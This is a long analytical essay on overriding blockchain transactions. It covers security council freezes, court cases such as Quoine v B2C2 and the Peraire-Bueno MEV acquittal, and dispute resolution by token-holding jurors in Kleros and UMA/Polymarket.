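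The Cronos case also weakens the claim that operators correct only clear thefts. The exploiter had used TONIC, the thinly traded token of the lending platform Tectonic, much as Eisenberg used MNGO at Mango. A New York jury, a judge and appeal prosecutors have spent years on whether Eisenberg's conduct was fraud, while the Cronos validators decided the practical outcome of their case in about a day, without hearing from the exploiter.

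An apparent theft may turn out not to be one. In September 2026 someone withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network, which is connected to Bitcoin. White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* quotes a message in the transaction in which the senders called themselves "whitehats", meaning researchers who take vulnerable funds to return them. The operators halted the network anyway. That was reasonable because a halt leaves time to find out whether the message is true, while a permanent transfer in the first hour would have been harder to justify.

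Supporters of override usually reply that dissenters can leave by keeping the old chain. This worked for Ethereum Classic because ether needs no issuer. It works less well now that so much of the money on blockchains is in dollar tokens. The issuer holds only one dollar for each token, so if a chain splits, it can honour the tokens on only one side, and those on the other become worthless. Arbitrum's users can withdraw their money, but keeping the old chain is even harder for them because the contracts that hold their deposits are on Ethereum and the council can upgrade them.

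Published criteria would help more. After the April freeze, several people on Arbitrum's forum who approved of it asked the council to publish when it may act, who may request action and what it must disclose afterwards. One of them, Robby Greenfield, noted that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that interacts with Arbitrum through Ethereum, and asked what would prevent it from adding the function again. Six months later the council used the same method on the Binance attacker. Elem and Talmon suggest borrowing limits from constitutional law, under which emergency measures must be a last resort, proportionate, and aimed at restoring normal conditions. Such limits make abuse easier to identify, but on a blockchain the key holders are often the ones who would have to enforce them.

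Delay gives users time to leave before a change takes effect. Delaying a freeze would defeat its purpose, since an exploiter could leave too, but delay suits the later decision about who gets the money. Powers can also expire, although Balancer's had expired when it needed them, and emergency powers in ordinary politics tend to last. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. A freeze could instead lapse unless a vote extended it, so that low turnout favoured the account holder. Under Arbitrum's rule, a freeze lasts until a vote ends it.

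### Orders from governments

The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* quotes Arbitrum's statement that the council had acted "with input from law enforcement" on the exploiter's identity. Using such input is sensible when the police know more than the council does. But once a council has moved one person's coins, a government can order it to use that power again, and the council can no longer say that doing so is impossible.

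Supporters can answer that the power existed before anyone used it. Anyone, including an official who wanted to seize coins, could read in Arbitrum's code that nine people could replace its contracts. This is a good reply to people who accept security councils but object to their using the power in obvious cases. It does not address the concerns of people who would prefer not to have a council. They can point to Ethereum, where a government would have to persuade or coerce a great many operators in different countries.

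The people who hold these keys appear to take the legal risk seriously. In its proposal, Binance promises to cover, without limit, the liabilities of the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that develops the network. New York law governs the proposal, and a court in New York County would hear any dispute. If a court order restricts the transfer, Binance will suspend the request, whatever the token holders have decided.

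## The case for override by courts and regulators

Binance's offer to cover the liabilities of Arbitrum's council suggests that keyholders can expect to answer in court for how they use their keys. Supporters of override by courts and regulators believe that everyone else should also remain subject to the law, whatever tool they use. In their view, a trader who acts through a smart contract is as responsible as one who telephones a broker. The SEC took this position in its 2017 report on The DAO, stating that automating a function with code does not exempt the conduct from federal securities law.

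Supporters of override also argue that law supplies protections that code lacks. A ledger records a sale signed at gunpoint the same way as a willing one, because both signatures are valid. A court can cancel the forced sale on grounds of duress, and it can consider whether one side lied or misunderstood the deal. Voters can replace the legislators who make many of the rules. The losing side in court can usually appeal, whereas the Cronos exploiter lost the money in about a day without a hearing.

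*Contracts Ex Machina* (2017), by the American legal scholars Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell, explains why smart contracts are unlikely to replace contract law. A smart contract makes sure that the parties perform, but contract law mostly deals with grievances afterwards, and people will still have grievances when performance is automatic. Automatic performance also changes who has to sue. A buyer who thinks the goods are defective can normally refuse to pay and wait for the seller to go to court. If a program has already paid, the buyer has to sue to get the money back.

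### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Judges do not always undo an automated deal when the result looks absurd. The best-known example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The trades took place in an exchange's own database rather than on a blockchain, but programs made them without human involvement.

Quoine ran the exchange and also made around 98% of the market-making trades on it, meaning trades from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. Its pricing program copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. The existing orders gradually ran out. On 19 April, the following happened:

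1. With so few orders left, Quoine's software concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans.
2. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.
3. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It found too few and used a fallback price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had entered months earlier: 10 bitcoin for one ether.
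4. Once the cheaper offers had gone, this was the best price, and the exchange matched the orders.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether to Quoine's customers for 3,092 bitcoin, or about 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the same ether would normally have fetched about 12. One of the customers, Pulsar, had only some 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's software didn't check this and sold 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

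B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The court ruled against an administrator's override and in favour of the result the programs had produced, because the written agreement called a filled order "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that this statement had not become part of the agreement.

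Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. A court may also cancel a contract if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. These rules are hard to apply to two programs trading around midnight, because programs have no knowledge and the people behind them were unaware of the trades.

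Four of the five judges asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he set it to take advantage of that. They took into account anything he learned up to the moment of the trade. A programmer who discovers a counterparty's mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it is therefore in no better legal position than one who planned to do so from the start.

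Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He used it mainly to keep his program working when the exchange had too few orders and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered what might happen to customers with loans. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

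The majority also thought the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. They had placed orders to buy at the best available price, and they got that price. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared this with *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a buyer wrongly believed that some oats were old. He had to accept the new oats unless their age was part of the bargain, even if the seller had noticed his error.

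An exploiter would usually find it harder than Boonen did to deny knowing about the mistake. The DAO attacker used a program built to collect the same payment repeatedly, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for writing one. The victims could still struggle to show that they were mistaken about a term, as the law requires. If the code was the contract, investors who misunderstood it were arguably mistaken about its terms, but those who merely assumed that it had no bugs were more like the buyer of the oats. The court left open whether it could cancel a contract for a mistake like the buyer's.

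### The email at 6:15 the next morning

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a contract term, but he thought that a sufficiently fundamental mistake of another kind should allow a court to cancel the trades.

Mance objected that the majority's test required too much foresight from a programmer. Boonen could have failed it only if he had predicted these particular trades, or had believed that no trade could happen at his price except by mistake. When people trade face to face, a court considers what they knew about the market at the time. Mance did not think this information should become irrelevant because the parties had left the trading to computers. He would have asked what a trader who saw the completed trades would have thought. B2C2 had in effect answered this question at 6:15 the next morning, when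 it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He thought the winner should not be able to keep the profit if both sides recognise a fundamental mistake as soon as a person looks at the trades, and nobody else has been affected.

The majority replied that the parties had agreed to let programs trade for them and had not reserved a right to review the results, so a court that added such a right would be changing their deal. The majority also considered the email irrelevant because Boonen sent it after the contracts were made.

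Mance's approach suits exploits better, because people tend to recognise a flaw only after someone has used it. It would also create little uncertainty for ordinary traders if applied to trades at 250 times the market price. But it depends on acting before other people acquire the coins. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not use these sales as an argument against undoing the trades, but after an exploit on a public blockchain, other people would often acquire the coins within minutes. A court might still order the exploiter to pay the value in money.

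Both opinions deal with deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### If the code and the text conflict

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, also thinks existing contract law can handle most of these problems. For example, a court can order the person who received the coins to send them back in a new transaction. The Commission's *Smart legal contracts* (2021) concluded that English law could accommodate agreements written partly or wholly in code without a new statute.

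The Commission advised parties to state which version prevails if their code and their written text conflict. The DAO's terms had put the code first. Giving the code priority suits someone who has tested it and wants to rely on the result, but it makes a programming error binding unless another legal rule helps the loser. If the text prevails, a judge can compare the program's output with it, although the money may be gone by then. Parties could also let the code control routine calculations and the text control everything else.

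A ranking clause has limited effect. It binds only the people who agreed to it, and courts are generally unwilling to let someone use a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud. The clause also has to be part of the agreement. Quoine had written a sentence that might have allowed it to cancel the trades, but put it in a document that was not part of the agreement.

Whether the code takes precedence matters more when it runs a whole organisation. In a 2024 paper on DAOs, the Law Commission saw no current need for a special type of company for them in England and Wales. An organisation that never registers may still count as a partnership, which can make its members personally liable for its debts. Wyoming, by contrast, has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. The company's public filing must identify the smart contracts used to run it.

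The debate in Wyoming is about how far a company's smart contracts should prevail over its written articles. Members vote and receive money through the code, and many will never read the articles, which is a reason to let the code prevail. But lenders and courts rely on the written documents. If the code always prevailed, someone who bought enough tokens to capture a vote, as the Neutron attacker did for $20,200, would have a good claim to be the company's lawful manager. As passed in 2021, the law allowed algorithms to manage a company only if its smart contracts could be updated, evidently because legislators wanted someone to be able to correct a mistake.

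### Deceiving a trading bot

A victim who cannot rely on the contract may hope that prosecutors will treat the exploit as fraud. Fraud normally requires a lie, and the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno tested whether a person can lie to a trading bot on a network that has no terms of service. In April 2023 the brothers took about $25 million from three traders who ran "sandwich" bots. Such a bot looks for someone else's pending purchase, buys the same token first to push up the price, and sells as soon as the other purchase goes through.

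Most Ethereum validators use free software called MEV-Boost to let specialist firms, called builders, choose and order the transactions in a block. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from arranging transactions. An intermediary called a relay first shows the validator only a summary of the block, called a header. The validator has to sign the header before the relay releases the contents, so the validator cannot read the trades and then change them.

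The brothers ran several validators. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how they placed eight bait transactions that attracted the bots. When one of their validators had its turn to add a block, it signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers could then rearrange the block and replace the bait purchases with sales, which left the bots with tokens they could not easily resell.

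Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. In closing arguments, the prosecutor Danielle Kudla conceded that there was no law specifically on blockchain fraud, but argued that people may not lie for personal gain on Ethereum any more than on the telephone. ForkLog reports that the jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words like "unlawful" and "misleading". They could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025.

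At a hearing in early 2026, covered in DL News' *Court dispatch*, the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them. Prosecutors said they had lied twice, first with the bait transactions and then with the false header. The defence replied that a pending transaction is not a promise about the order of trades. It also pointed to Eisenberg's acquittal on wire fraud, and noted that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. Kudla thought this made no difference. MEV-Boost's specifications said it was designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks, and its developers had fixed the bug within 24 hours.

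Clarke asked whether Ethereum's own penalty for validators, the loss of part of their deposit, could count as a rule. The brothers had incurred this penalty, which their lawyer called merely a "disincentive". If he is right, they paid a fee for a permitted move rather than a punishment for breaking a rule. The code deducts the same amount in either case, so to decide which it was, a court has to look at what the network's developers and users intended.

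On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers on every count. A lie is wire fraud only if it is material, meaning it could influence the person or system that receives it. She found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. In her view, the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost but was not fraud. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also found no misrepresentation in the bait transactions, and noted that the brothers had not placed them on a regulated market with rules against this conduct.

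The decision is probably final. Prosecutors could appeal Eisenberg's acquittal because an appeals court could restore the jury's guilty verdict. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after the jury deadlocks.

Under Clarke's reasoning about the header, an input that a program doesn't check can hardly ever be a material lie. If the relay had checked the two fields, the false values would have mattered, but the trick would also have failed. Many exploits work because a program accepts an input without checking it, so the missing check that makes the exploit possible would also give the exploiter a defence. This is a reasonable reading of a law about deception, but it makes the wire fraud statute a poor tool for dealing with exploits.

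Other laws may fit better. Clarke stressed that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or violated laws that prosecutors had not used. *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* argues that the CFTC's rule against manipulative devices could cover some sandwich trades and oracle manipulation even without a false statement. The traders might also have a civil claim, because the brothers designed their bait for bots that would misjudge it. That is close to what the Singapore judges said would count against a programmer, although their ruling does not bind an American court.

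### The charges against Andean Medjedovic

Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn brought a wider range of charges against Andean Medjedovic, a young Canadian mathematician, in an indictment made public in February 2025. They accuse him of taking about $65 million from two trading platforms, Indexed Finance in October 2021 and KyberSwap in November 2023. In both cases he allegedly used large amounts of borrowed tokens to distort the prices the contracts calculated, then withdrew other people's money at those prices.

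The five counts against Medjedovic are wire fraud, unauthorised damage to a protected computer, attempted extortion, money laundering and conspiracy to launder money. For the computer count, prosecutors don't have to prove that he lied to anyone, but they do have to show that the damage was unauthorised. Medjedovic could respond with a version of "code is law", arguing that a contract open to everyone authorises whatever it executes.

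The extortion count concerns the defendant's alleged demand, after the KyberSwap exploit, for control of the platform in exchange for returning about half of the money. Although this looks like a crime whatever the code allowed, the count depends partly on whether he was entitled to the money. If he was, offering half of it for control of the platform would be closer to an ordinary business proposal.

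Medjedovic was at large when prosecutors announced the charges. He had already failed to appear in a civil case in Ontario over the Indexed Finance tokens, and a judge there had issued a warrant for his arrest in December 2021.

### Defendants, districts and fair warning

The Ontario judge knew whom to arrest, but when an exploiter is anonymous, a court has to go after the coins first. The Singapore judges cited a 2018 English order that froze particular holdings of bitcoin and ether, and a Canadian ruling that let a company trace ether it had sent by mistake. In 2022 the English High Court allowed a claimant to serve legal papers on unknown defendants by sending a token to their wallets. Orders like these can work if the coins reach an exchange that obeys the court, but an exploiter who never uses such an exchange can ignore them.

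Better drafting could help only if a platform required its users to identify themselves, and many platforms exist because their users want to stay anonymous. Legislation can do somewhat more. Identity checks at exchanges make stolen coins harder to spend. A 2025 British law, based on the Law Commission's recommendations, confirmed that digital assets can be property even if they don't fit the traditional categories. This strengthens a claim to stolen coins but doesn't identify the thief.

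Prosecutors lost both commodities convictions in the Eisenberg case over venue, but that problem is easier to fix. A platform can use its terms to choose a court for civil disputes between users, though not for a criminal trial. Congress cannot abolish the constitutional venue requirement, but it decides which acts make up a crime and could give more weight to where the victims suffered the harm. Prosecutors can often avoid the problem without a new law by bringing the case where the defendant was during the exploit.

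Fair notice is a more serious objection. People should be able to find out in advance what is criminal. The policy group Coin Center opposed the Peraire-Bueno prosecution and, according to DL News, called it an attempt to "impose a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators. The jury's requests for definitions give this complaint some support. A company that runs a platform can solve much of the notice problem by publishing terms that forbid particular conduct. This would be difficult on Ethereum, which has no operator that could make every user accept terms.

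A statute could forbid validators from altering a block after seeing its contents through a relay. That would give clear warning, but it would cover only a known trick, and the next exploit would probably be different. Broader offences such as market manipulation cover new methods but are less clear about what they forbid. Judges may accept that vagueness if the conduct resembles something long forbidden elsewhere, as the judge in Eisenberg's case did when he rejected the fair-notice argument.

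### Code that nobody controls

Courts give orders to people, so a program that nobody can change is largely out of their reach. The US Treasury faced this problem after it sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pool users' coins to hide where they came from, and North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Several users sued, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024). The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

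The ruling concerned what the statute covered, and the judges left it to Congress to update the law. Congress could extend sanctions to ownerless software, but officials could still only punish people who used the contracts or processed their transactions. The contracts would keep running for anyone willing to take the risk. A court could still pursue developers for what they did while they had control, or users who laundered money.

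A court can have a smart contract changed only if someone holds a key to change it, and that key has to be built in before the code is released. Wyoming's 2021 law made this a condition of registration for companies managed by algorithms. A legislature could require it for every smart contract that holds other people's money. Courts could then give orders to the keyholder, but the key would also give thieves, governments and the keyholder a way to take the money.

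## Arbitration by token-holding jurors

A smart contract can limit a key holder's power by listing a few possible outcomes in advance and letting the holder choose only among those. People who favour this middle position want the parties to agree beforehand on who may change a result and by what procedure, which the programming language Stipula allows.

Singh and Chopra (2018), in *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications*, object that an ordinary smart contract takes control away from the parties because it acts by itself. They would have the program define what each party owes the others and report any breach, and let an organisation decide the consequences. In their example, a nurse shares a patient's records with a cardiologist without the patient's consent, which the rules forbid. The program detects the breach and the hospital investigates. If it finds that the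 patient was in an emergency and could not consent, it may reward the nurse. Code that blocked the transfer would have kept the records from a doctor who needed them.

Two strangers who trade on a blockchain usually share no organisation that could judge a dispute between them. Kleros, a system that runs on Ethereum, offers them paid jurors whom a program picks at random.

### A quarrel over a website

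Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, describe a typical case. Alice, an entrepreneur in France, hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website for a couple of hundred dollars. She thinks the work is poor, and he thinks it is what they agreed. The sum is too small for a lawyer. Under Kleros, the dispute would go as follows:

1. Before Bob starts, Alice pays the price into an escrow contract that names Kleros as arbitrator. The contract sets the number of jurors and lists the possible rulings, which are to refund Alice, to pay Bob, or to give Bob another week.
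2. People who want to work as jurors stake PNK, Kleros's token, in a court that suits their skills, such as the one for website quality.
3. When Alice raises a dispute, a program draws the jurors. Someone who has staked twice as many tokens has twice the chance in each draw, and may get two votes in the same case.
4. Alice and Bob submit evidence, and the jurors read it along with the court's written policies.
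5. Each juror publishes a code computed from their vote and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the vote from the code. After the deadline the jurors reveal their votes and numbers, and the program checks them against the codes, so nobody can copy a colleague or switch sides late.
6. The escrow contract carries out the ruling with the most votes, and Kleros pays the jurors who voted for it.

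Suppose three jurors have each staked 100 tokens worth $1 each, the court puts 30% of each stake at risk, and the fee is $10 per juror. Two vote for Alice and one for Bob. The juror who voted for Bob loses 30 tokens and earns no fee. The other two split those tokens and the $30 in fees, so each receives 15 tokens and $15. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* (2023) describes outvoted jurors as losing their entire stake, which would give each of the other two 50 tokens. But according to Kleros's own paper, outvoted jurors lose only a fixed share of the court's minimum stake.

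Bob can appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one:

| Round | New jurors | Jurors in all earlier rounds | Fees at $10 per juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing | 3 | 0 | $30 |
| First appeal | 7 | 3 | $70 |
| Second appeal | 15 | 10 | $150 |
| Third appeal | 31 | 25 | $310 |

Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* points out that under this rule, the new jurors always outnumber the old ones. The rule also makes appeals expensive, and a third would cost more than the website. Later appeals may go to a more general court, where more people have staked tokens but fewer know anything about websites. Under the General Court's policy, jurors who lack the necessary skills should uphold the earlier ruling unless they see signs of an attack, such as bribery.

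A rich party could keep appealing until the other side runs out of money. Some contracts require both sides to fund an appeal, and a side that fails to pay loses by default. Kleros therefore lets outsiders pay for a side they expect to win, in return for part of the opponent's deposit. This helps a poor party with an obviously good case. Lesaege and colleagues concede that if the outcome is uncertain, both sides may fail to find backers, because the jurors' fees come out of the backers' deposits.

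Kleros had competitors with much the same design. Aragon Court, which opened in 2020, also drew jurors from people who had staked its token, and it penalised jurors who voted against the final ruling.

### Paying jurors to agree with each other

Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with the final ruling, because no program can determine the right answer. The hope that this will produce honest rulings comes from an idea of the game theorist Thomas Schelling. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth's only advantage is that each person expects the other to think of it. An answer that people settle on for this reason is called a Schelling point.

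Buterin proposed using the same effect to establish facts. If many people separately report whether it rained in Paris this morning, and only those who give the majority answer get paid, the truth is the answer each person can most easily expect the others to give.

Lesaege and colleagues work out when this makes careful voting worthwhile. Suppose the other jurors all study the case, and a careful juror picks the winning answer with probability *p*. With *M* jurors, a fee *f*, a deposit *D* at risk and effort worth *e*, the careful juror expects to gain:

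(f + D) × (1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e

A juror who does not read the case and still picks the winner with probability *t* expects:

(t / p) × (f + D) × (1 − (1 − p)^M) − D

In the website case, each of the three jurors has $10 in fees and $30 at risk. If careful jurors are right 90% of the time and put in $5 worth of effort, careful voting earns them about $5 per case, while tossing a coin loses about $8. But if freelancers win 85% of these disputes, a juror who always votes for the freelancer earns almost $8 without reading the evidence. To make that habit unprofitable, the court would have to put about $167 at risk for the same $10 fee, which would also deter many honest jurors. The incentive to read the evidence is therefore weakest in courts where one side usually wins.

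Whether a website is good enough is also a vaguer question than whether it rained. Critics of Kleros have warned that jurors may converge on whatever answer suits the least sophisticated among them. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* prints the project's reply, which deals mainly with the related charge of laziness and says that lazy jurors will lose money on average. Whether they do depends on the figures, as the example shows. The reply also doesn't help an expert who notices a subtle fault in Bob's code and has to guess whether the other two jurors will notice it.

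Appeals give the expert some reason to vote honestly anyway, because the final ruling determines the payments in every round. If the expert loses two to one and an appeal reverses the result, the expert collects all $30 of the first round's fees and the other two jurors' 60 tokens. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. The incentive works only if somebody is likely to pay for the appeal.

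### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In January 2015, before Kleros existed, Andrew Miller came up with an attack on any scheme that pays people to vote with the majority. Buterin (2015) explained how it works in *The P + epsilon Attack*, where *P* is the reward for being in the majority and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose the reward is $10 and the true answer to a question is No. A briber promises $11 to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins. Each voter then faces these payments:

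| | Vote No (true) | Vote Yes (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | $10 | $11 from the briber |
| Most others vote Yes | $0 | $10 |

Voting Yes pays better whatever the others do. If all the voters see this, Yes wins, and the briber owes nothing. The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable, and could lock it in a smart contract, for example. If the attack works, the briber gets that money back.

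In a LessWrong discussion of *The P + epsilon Attack*, DanielVarga objected that the table leaves out the case where a voter's own choice decides the result. If 98 other people split evenly, Yes and No both pay $10, since whichever side the last voter joins becomes the majority. Voting Yes is therefore not always strictly better, but in this example it is never worse, so the objection matters mostly to voters who care about something besides the payment. A large token holder might, because a false ruling could reduce the value of the tokens.

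Deposits increase the bribe an attacker must promise. In the website case, a juror who expects an honest majority earns $10 by joining it and loses $30 by opposing it, so the briber has to promise each juror more than $40. Buterin also considered having each round of voters decide who deserved payment in the previous round, an arrangement similar to Kleros's appeals. An attacker would then have to corrupt all the later rounds too. But if the attacker paid the bribes in one distant round regardless of its result, voters in the rounds before it would expect this and start cooperating with the attacker. Buterin concluded that larger deposits were a simpler way to raise the price of an attack, though they leave the basic incentive in place.

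Voters could also defend against the bribe by coordinating so that a slim majority votes truthfully while the rest collect the bribe. This would maximise the group's earnings, but the plan would fail because each member would still earn more by always voting as the briber wants.

Buterin didn't think the attack made such schemes useless. Bitcoin is vulnerable to a similar attack, since someone could promise miners slightly more than the normal reward to work on a losing version of the chain, yet it has survived. Perhaps enough people behave honestly to make attackers doubt they would succeed. Lesaege and colleagues tested a bribe of this kind in Doges on Trial, an early Kleros pilot, and argue that the prospect of being the only honest voter makes the bribe less tempting.

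An attacker with enough tokens doesn't need to bribe anyone. The price of PNK would rise as the attacker bought it, and probably collapse once people saw that the court was corrupt. As a last defence, honest holders can start a copy of Kleros in which the attacker's tokens are worth little, though the attacker would still win the original case. Ethereum's users adopted much the same remedy in 2016. It depends on the informal agreement that a written procedure was supposed to replace.

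### Did Strategy sell bitcoin in May?

The largest real test of voting by token holders is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if the bet is right. Since 2022 it has used UMA, an oracle whose token holders settle disputed questions.

Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, typically between two hours and two days, it stands. On Polymarket, a first challenge restarts the process and a second sends the question to a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the length of a vote as 48 to 96 hours, after which those who voted for the wrong answer lose some of their stake. Voters are not selected at random, so a large holder can vote all their tokens in every case.

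Most questions never reach the jurors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* estimates that people dispute about 1.5% of UMA's proposed answers. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1%. These rates are low mainly because many bets have an obvious answer, and they don't measure how well UMA handles the rest. Briefs (2026), citing a Bloomberg analysis, reports 230 contested contracts in April 2026 alone, with more than $1 billion in trading volume.

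Many of these disputes are about the wording of a bet. The Defiant describes a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket told voters that a sale confirmed after the deadline did not count. Traders who had bet on Yes replied that the rules referred to the date of the sale, not the date of its disclosure. While the vote was pending, a Yes share cost 12 cents.

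Polymarket had no power to override the vote, but its statement probably mattered a lot. A voter who thinks the sale counts, but expects others to follow Polymarket, would expect to lose money by voting Yes. Whoever speaks first and prominently can thus create the Schelling point. Barron's (2026) describes a similar case, in which prices seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote in a chat group. A secret ballot offers little protection if important voters announce their votes.

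The rules can also change during a market's life. Nechepurenko matched market creators' clarifications to the questions lodged with UMA. In 83% of these matches, the clarification came after the question was lodged but before anyone had proposed an answer. Some traders may therefore have bet under wording that differed from what the voters later applied. Clarifying a vague rule is often sensible, but it weakens the claim that everyone agreed to the terms in advance.

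Other disputes concerned politics and diplomacy:

- In March 2025 a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April unexpectedly settled as Yes. As bitbank's *Polymarket、UMAトークンの大口保有者によるガバナンス攻撃に直面* reported, Polymarket acknowledged that a large UMA holder had distorted the outcome, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.
- In June 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, wore an outfit that the BBC and others called a suit. According to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, a market on whether he would wear one before July was nevertheless heading for No. It had a volume of $237 million.
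- In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the bet required a "permanent" end to hostilities.

The mineral case is the clearest failure, because Polymarket blamed a token holder for the result. In the other two cases, honest people could disagree about the wording, and a panel of judges might also have split, though judges would normally have no money on the outcome.

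### Voters with bets of their own

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on blockchain prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. If a wrong ruling lowers the token's price, the next attack becomes cheaper. Kleros draws jurors at random, which makes it harder for a large holder to choose which cases to decide, but such a holder still gets more seats over time than smaller holders.

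A Wall Street Journal analysis in May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. It also found that at least one voter had a direct financial stake in about one in five disputes. Barron's randomly sampled 50 markets settled by UMA votes and found that some voters had live bets on the result in 36 of them. In every case, those voters chose the side they had bet on. The two shares may differ because the analyses covered different periods or matched anonymous wallets differently, so neither is precise.

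A perfect match between votes and bets does not prove corruption, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is No will probably both bet on No and vote for it. It would be stronger evidence of corruption if voters with bets reached different conclusions from those without. DL News found that prominent members of one trading chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost. One of them, who uses the name Kylasa, denied wrongdoing and said members often disagreed about outcomes. Still, few people would accept an arbitrator who had bet on their case, however sincere. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

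Some competitors have dropped token votes. On Hyperliquid, the chain's validators run software that reads a source named in advance. This works for questions about a price, but less well for disputes over the meaning of a word like "permanent". Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, settles disputes itself under rules filed with the CFTC, so its customers know whom to blame and sue, but they have to trust the company.

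### The Mexican award

A ruling by anonymous jurors has legal force only if a court recognises it. On 28 May 2021, a Mexican court enforced an award based on a Kleros decision in a lease dispute. Chevalier (2022), in *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*, calls this the first such case but stresses that the court did not enforce the Kleros decision directly.

The parties had appointed an ordinary arbitrator and told him to send the case to Kleros. According to the procedure quoted by asialaw, he would then take Kleros's decision, "incorporate it into his arbitral award" and sign the result. The judge therefore received a conventional award signed by an arbitrator. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) explains that Mexican law requires only the original award and the arbitration agreement, or certified copies, and that judges may not review the merits. According to Kleros' *How to Enforce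 Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?*, the court checked that neither the clause nor the proceedings broke any law, and ordered enforcement. The case shows that lawyers can put a token vote inside a conventional award, but not that a judge would enforce the vote alone.

A Kleros ruling would be harder to enforce abroad. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with a few exceptions. Under Article V, a court may refuse if the losing side had no proper notice of the arbitrator's appointment or could not present its case. A presentation from Swiss Arbitration raises this problem for Kleros, whose jurors are anonymous and chosen at random. Because the parties don't know who the jurors are, they can't object to one with a conflict of interest, such as a relative of the other party, as they could in an ordinary arbitration.

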